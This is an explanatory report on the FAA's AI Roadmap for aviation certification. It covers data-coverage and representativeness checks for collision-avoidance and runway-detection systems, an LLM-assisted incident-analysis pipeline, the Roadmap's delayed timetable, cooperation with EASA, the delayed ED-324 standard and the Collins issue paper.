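Researchers have since made the requirement easier to measure. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center divided the operational design domain of a collision-avoidance system into small ranges, or bins, and checked which combinations of bins their data covered. The domain's variables included the other aircraft's relative altitude, each aircraft's rate of climb and the time until their closest approach.

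The full grid had about 55 million combinations. The team reduced it to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and holding the other aircraft's climb rate fixed. Their 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered only 6,455 of these, or 3.36%, with an average of about 300 rows each.

Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict. At a maximum climb rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can climb about 530 feet in ten seconds, so they excluded combinations with another aircraft 1,000 feet above and ten seconds to go. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2.62%. The earlier simulations had not aimed for full coverage, and the method is useful because it lists the gaps for engineers to fill. But a combination counts as covered if the data contains just one row for it, even if the system gives the wrong advice there.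 The team therefore called coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient.

A companion paper by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), deals with uneven sampling. For each variable, it compares the expected share of the data in each bin, *P*, with the actual share, *Q*, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

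*D* = Σ *P* × log(*P* / *Q*)

*D* is zero when the shares match. EASA asks for representative data but sets no numerical limit, so the team proposed its own scale, where a value below 0.05 is excellent and 0.5 or more is a failure.

Applied to the runway example, with equal numbers of pictures for the 54 covered combinations, the check gives:

| Variable | Expected share | Share in the data | *D* |
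|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Night 25% | Night 16.7% | 0.022 |
| Weather | Haze 20%, snow 20% | Haze 16.7%, snow 16.7% | 0.010 |
| Runway surface | 33.3% each | 33.3% each | 0 |

All three variables score as excellent, although the data contain no pictures of haze or snow at night. The check misses this gap because it tests each variable on its own. Stefani and colleagues then check combinations of variables separately, which would find the gap.

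Even together, the two checks cannot find a condition that nobody listed. If glare from wet pavement confuses the detector and glare is not among the variables, the data can fill the grid and still be incomplete. Collision avoidance is an easier case because a few numbers describe an encounter, whereas a camera picture can vary in countless ways. Pham's statement still holds for the runway detector, because engineers can now measure completeness against a list of conditions but have no general way to show that the list is complete.

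### From incident reports to early warnings

In the other half of the FAA's program, AI for safety, the first priority is finding early signs of trouble in operating data. Pham gave the Paris audience an example based on reports from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots and others. Pham's steps were:

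1. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, puts all the reports into the same keywords.
2. Analysts explore the data for relevant factors.
3. Data mining groups similar events.
4. Further analysis looks for correlations and for causes and effects.
5. Analysts build a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to each type of event.
6. The fault tree provides early warnings.

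Suppose one pilot writes "lined up with the taxiway" and another writes "mistook the parallel strip for 27". The language model might give both reports the keyword "wrong surface". A fault tree could show that a landing on a taxiway requires two failures: the crew lines up with the wrong surface, and nobody notices in time. If the crew lines up wrongly on one approach in 1,000, and one in 100 of those errors goes unnoticed, the expected rate is one taxiway landing in 100,000 approaches. If wrong line-ups tripled at one airport, analysts could act before anyone landed on the taxiway. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but haze could easily cause both.

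Finding causes is the hardest step. If 80% of the reports in a group mention darkness, this suggests that darkness is a cause only if fewer than 80% of all flights were at night. Analysts need data on uneventful flights to check this, and incident reports do not contain them. Pham's concern about oversampling also applies here, since two pilots and a controller may all report the same event. If the language model assigns the wrong keyword in the first step, the error carries through to the fault tree.

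Pham presented no results from this example, such as groups of events, a finished fault tree or a warning checked against later incidents. A month after the RTCA webinar, RTCA reported that Pham was looking forward to seeing research on AI for safety. Pawlyk (2026) later reported in Politico that the FAA, in a separate project, was deploying a tool from the technology company Palantir to predict problems with takeoffs and landings.

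## Timetables and work with industry

Pham planned to finish the Roadmap in ten months, but it took about twenty. Much of the follow-up work depends on companies, which bring projects to the FAA, comment on its plans and help write technical standards.

### The plan and the outcome

In February 2023, Pham showed REDAC's aircraft safety subcommittee a chart covering January to October of that year. It listed seven activities: assessing the technology, organizing a team, preparing documentation, collaborating with industry, interacting with foreign regulators, seeking the FAA's approval, and rolling out the finished Roadmap. He showed the full committee the same schedule in April.

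In September 2024, Pham gave the actual dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | The FAA hires Pham |
| January 2023 | Planning begins |
| May 2023 | Writing begins |
| September 2023 | First internal review |
| October 2023 | First discussion with industry |
| January 2024 | Second internal review |
| March 2024 | Second discussion with industry |
| April 2024 | Final internal review |
| June 2024 | Final draft |
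| August 2024 | Release |

Writing started late, when four of the ten months had passed, but most of the delay came afterwards. The release came eleven months after the first internal review. Pham told Adams that "every time we had a conversation, we evolved it". Ten extra months is a modest delay for a document that needed two rounds of discussion with industry and three reviews inside the agency, and it matters less than whether the advisers got the document they had asked for.

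### What the advisers asked for

The subcommittee first asked for a roadmap in spring 2022. The FAA's response included its work with NASA on verifying autonomous systems, titled "Autonomy V&V Vision 2045". The subcommittee welcomed that work but pointed out that autonomy and AI are different. Conventional software can fly an aircraft without a pilot, and some uses of AI only advise a crew. The subcommittee repeated its request and warned that companies were reluctant to put AI into new products because they did not know how the FAA would certify it.

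Pham reproduced this finding at the start of the February briefing. The subcommittee wanted to know in what order the FAA would release guidance on three subjects. The table compares the subcommittee's requests with what the FAA wrote in the Roadmap.

| Guidance requested | The FAA's answer in the Roadmap | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying systems of different criticality | Guidance will start with low-criticality uses and end with the most critical | None for each level; shared methods for high criticality "might be possible in three to five years" |
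| Certifying AI trained and tested on different types and sources of data | Research will compare training methods, but guidance on data has no place in the sequence | None |
| Updating models in certified systems | Every new version must go through safety assurance, and future methods should cover revisions | None |

The FAA therefore answered the first request in outline and left the other two mostly open. A company planning a runway detector in 2024 could learn that it should begin with a use where failure would do little harm, but not when the FAA would decide whether simulated pictures count as training data, or how much testing a retrained detector would need. At a 2025 industry panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation still called safe updating "the next big question", according to Autonomy Global.

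The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a policy memo by the end of 2024, and to issue position papers on particular uses of machine learning in the first quarter of 2026. It listed the date for advisory circulars, which would describe accepted methods for applicants in general, as "TBD".

### The argument for being second

EASA had published its first AI roadmap in February 2020, so any FAA roadmap would come second. Pham defended this in February 2023 with closing slides called "History of SECOND". They showed well-known products beside earlier ones: Windows 2.0 after IBM's DOS, Internet Explorer after Netscape Navigator, Google after Yahoo and AltaVista, the iPod after the Diamond Rio music player, iTunes after Napster, and the iPhone after the BlackBerry. On the last slide, Pham added the two roadmaps and concluded that being second "allows a learning opportunity from the FIRST".

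Pham's examples show that a latecomer can win, but they include only latecomers that won. Finding out whether coming late helps would require counting the failures too. Microsoft, which appears twice as a successful follower, also made the Zune after the iPod, Bing after Google and Windows Phone after the iPhone, and none of these overtook its rival.

A company that launches late suffers most of the harm itself, whereas much of the harm from a regulator's delay falls on applicants. But the FAA can learn more from EASA than Apple could from BlackBerry, because EASA publishes its guidance and has no reason to withhold it.

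Pham told Adams that EASA had been "very instrumental" in explaining the problem when Pham joined the FAA. In September 2024, Pham wrote that EASA's pioneering work, and industry's experience with it, "helped inform the development of the FAA Roadmap".

The FAA also chose a different approach from EASA's. In April 2023, Pham drew EASA's method as a chain from system requirements through training data and the neural network to the finished software, with questions for a reviewer along the way. In the FAA's version, Pham divided the chain into a developer's side, labeled "new technology", and a regulator's side, labeled "existing technology". The labels suggest Pham hoped to keep the FAA's review close to familiar engineering.

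The subcommittee had called other regulators' roadmaps "vague, ambiguous, and not useful to the industry". The FAA had this criticism before it wrote its own Roadmap, but it still left two of the three requests without a schedule.

EASA has meanwhile released for comment the last of the concept papers it planned under its second roadmap. The paper extends EASA's guidance to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. EASA (2026) presented the paper and a formal proposal on trustworthy AI at a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026.

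### The promised technical papers

According to RTCA's summary of its August 2024 webinar, Pham announced that the FAA would soon release a "Technical Concept Paper". The summary then refers to papers in the plural and lists their subjects: guidance on developing machine-learning software, the role of machine learning in model development, the software that carries out a model's calculations, and examples that compare particular uses with standards such as DO-178C.

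The following month, Pham included an FAA "Technical Document" on a timeline but gave no date for it. Late in 2024, Pham told Adams that the FAA was organizing technical documents based on its projects with industry and on research it had funded.

In February 2023, Pham defined a roadmap as a work schedule, normally accompanied by technical guidance that explains how to do the tasks. EASA issued its first guidance in December 2021, 22 months after its first roadmap. At the same pace, the FAA's guidance would have arrived in June 2026.

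The FAA published a related research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, that June. It covers work done between 2021 and 2024. In another FAA report, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied the Overarching Properties to an AI system that aligns an aircraft with a runway, and looked for failures that arise from the use of AI. The office named on Pham's Paris slides sponsored that work. Both are research reports that could help the FAA write guidance, but neither is clearly one of the papers Pham announced, so it is unclear whether the FAA kept that promise.

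### The delayed industry standard

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on the industry standard since 2019. The draft is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In August 2025, the committee presented it at an FAA meeting where companies and regulators exchange technical information about AI. SAE International and EUROCAE thanked Pham for the invitation.

SAE's first ballot had ended that April, and the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE had just opened its own consultation, which ran until mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, and warned that the schedule could change.

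The target date for ED-324 later changed. The program for a session on June 3, 2026, in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *AI/ML and Autonomy in Avionics* (2026), still gave mid-2026. The same month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed ED-324 among the standards under development. By late October, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a new target of December 31, 2026. There was no sign of publication by early December.

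The narrow scope of the first issue matters more than a six-month delay. The first issue stops at Level C, covers only supervised learning with frozen models, and leaves out information security and human factors.

The worked examples will also come later than planned. In 2025 the committee expected to publish them in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives the date as June 30, 2027. Companies may therefore have to apply the standard for several months without them.

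The FAA can't set the committee's pace, and the Roadmap gives no date for the standard. The delay still affects the FAA's plans, because the agency intends to base its guidance partly on industry standards.

### A curve without dates

Pham ended the Paris talk in May 2025 with the Gartner hype cycle, a chart in which expectations of a new technology climb to a peak, collapse, and then recover to a "Plateau of Productivity", where people use the technology routinely. Pham marked a point on the curve as "now" and wrote that the field needed to reach the plateau "as fast and as peacefully as possible".

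Pham gave no dates for any part of the curve, so it is only a hope and cannot serve as a timetable. Like the "History of SECOND" slides, the chart also has the weakness of showing only the path of a technology that succeeds, although some technologies never recover from the collapse.

### From single projects to general policy

The FAA uses what Pham calls the incremental approach in place of a detailed timetable. The agency works on specific projects before it writes general policy, and on low-criticality functions before high-criticality ones.

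The FAA invited people to its early meetings through industry bodies, which passed the invitations on to their members. Pham named five of these bodies to Adams: SAE, RTCA, the Aerospace Industries Association, AIAA and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. Some people also contacted Pham directly. Going through industry bodies is a quick way to reach engineers and manufacturers, but none of the five exists mainly to represent pilots or passengers.

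In the FAA's plan, the agency and an applicant first use an issue paper to agree on the evidence that the applicant's product needs. After several similar projects, the FAA writes a position paper on that type of use. It issues advisory circulars last, once the policy is stable and harmonized with other authorities.

Criticality depends on the aircraft as well as the function. The FAA suggested that Level D might be enough for a system on a small drone even if its failure could lead to a loss of control. A company could therefore try a runway detector on a small drone long before it tried one on an airliner.

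The FAA can learn from a year of low-risk service which kinds of evidence are useful, but that service can't supply the evidence needed for the highest levels. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each use a Level D function for 3,000 hours a year, and it never fails. By the formula given earlier, three million hours without a failure support a failure rate of about one in a million hours. The usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is a thousand times stricter. The count of failure-free hours also starts again if the company retrains the network.

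The FAA is similarly cautious about which subjects it takes on. When Adams asked about AI in pilot training, Pham replied, "We do one thing at a time", and explained that the FAA was starting with aviation software. His talks focus on onboard software, not the FAA's new AI tools for air traffic. Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that 23 House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office to review one of those tools, SMART, partly because they feared it might "hallucinate safety-critical information".

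### The Collins project

Collins Aerospace's altitude component is the clearest example of the incremental approach. Pham listed the same kind of function in Paris, directly after runway recognition. The FAA planned to study three types of use, and the component fits the first, in which a network quickly solves equations that would otherwise take too long to solve in flight. The other two were recognizing features in an image and understanding an aircraft's surroundings.

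Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year on this modest advisory function. Kyle Ford of Collins told the 2025 industry panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself", according to Autonomy Global.

The result was the approved issue paper, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The approval covers the means of compliance, which settles what Collins has to show, but the component itself needs separate approval. Ford said of the work with the FAA that "we proved it could be done", but this may refer only to the certification path, so it does not establish that the component has final approval.

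An issue paper applies to only one project, so a competitor with a similar network would benefit much more if the FAA published a position paper that turned the agreement into general criteria.

### Agreement with EASA

In September 2024, Pham said the goal of the FAA's work with EASA and other authorities was for each to accept the others' design approvals. If the FAA had approved a runway detector, for example, EASA would not have to repeat the whole review, and vice versa.

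Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "standards-first" and the FAA's as "applications-first". EASA writes objectives for all applicants and then applies them to projects, while the FAA works through individual projects first and generalizes later. Both agencies are starting with low-risk uses, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning in items at Levels A or B.

The order still matters to a company that wants both approvals. EASA asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. In an issue paper, the FAA might accept test results alone for a simple function, and the company would then have to produce the extra analysis for EASA. A standard accepted by both agencies could remove much of this duplication, which is another reason the delay to ED-324 matters.

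### The risk of learning from applicants

Wes Ryan, a Northrop Grumman engineer who spent 20 years at the FAA, told the 2025 panel that the agency wants industry "to help teach the regulator". The danger is that companies will teach the FAA to ask for the evidence they find easiest to provide.

The FAA has good reason to take that risk. It wrote in the Roadmap that it could not rely on its conventional aviation experience for AI. Aerospace America, the AIAA's magazine, reported that Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies AI safety at Stanford, made a similar point at an AIAA forum. Kochenderfer said that regulators may at first lack deep technical expertise and that developers are best placed to describe the limits of their own technology. But Kochenderfer warned against leaving all the validation to the engineers who build a system.

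The FAA has some protection against this. It planned to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and it planned to take part directly in those projects because the technology is new. It funds its own research and can get advice from universities and government laboratories as well as from applicants. Its criticism of the committee's draft standard also shows that it does not simply accept what industry writes.

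These measures do less to address the subtler problem that applicants choose the projects. Companies have good reason to begin with easy ones, and the FAA encourages them to. Collins could check its network against an older algorithm, but the developers of a runway detector would not have one. If the FAA based its general criteria on several projects like Collins's, those criteria could be sound for calculations but too weak for vision, even if every company had acted in good faith. The FAA would learn more about the limits of its methods from a single vision project by another company than from several more altitude calculators.
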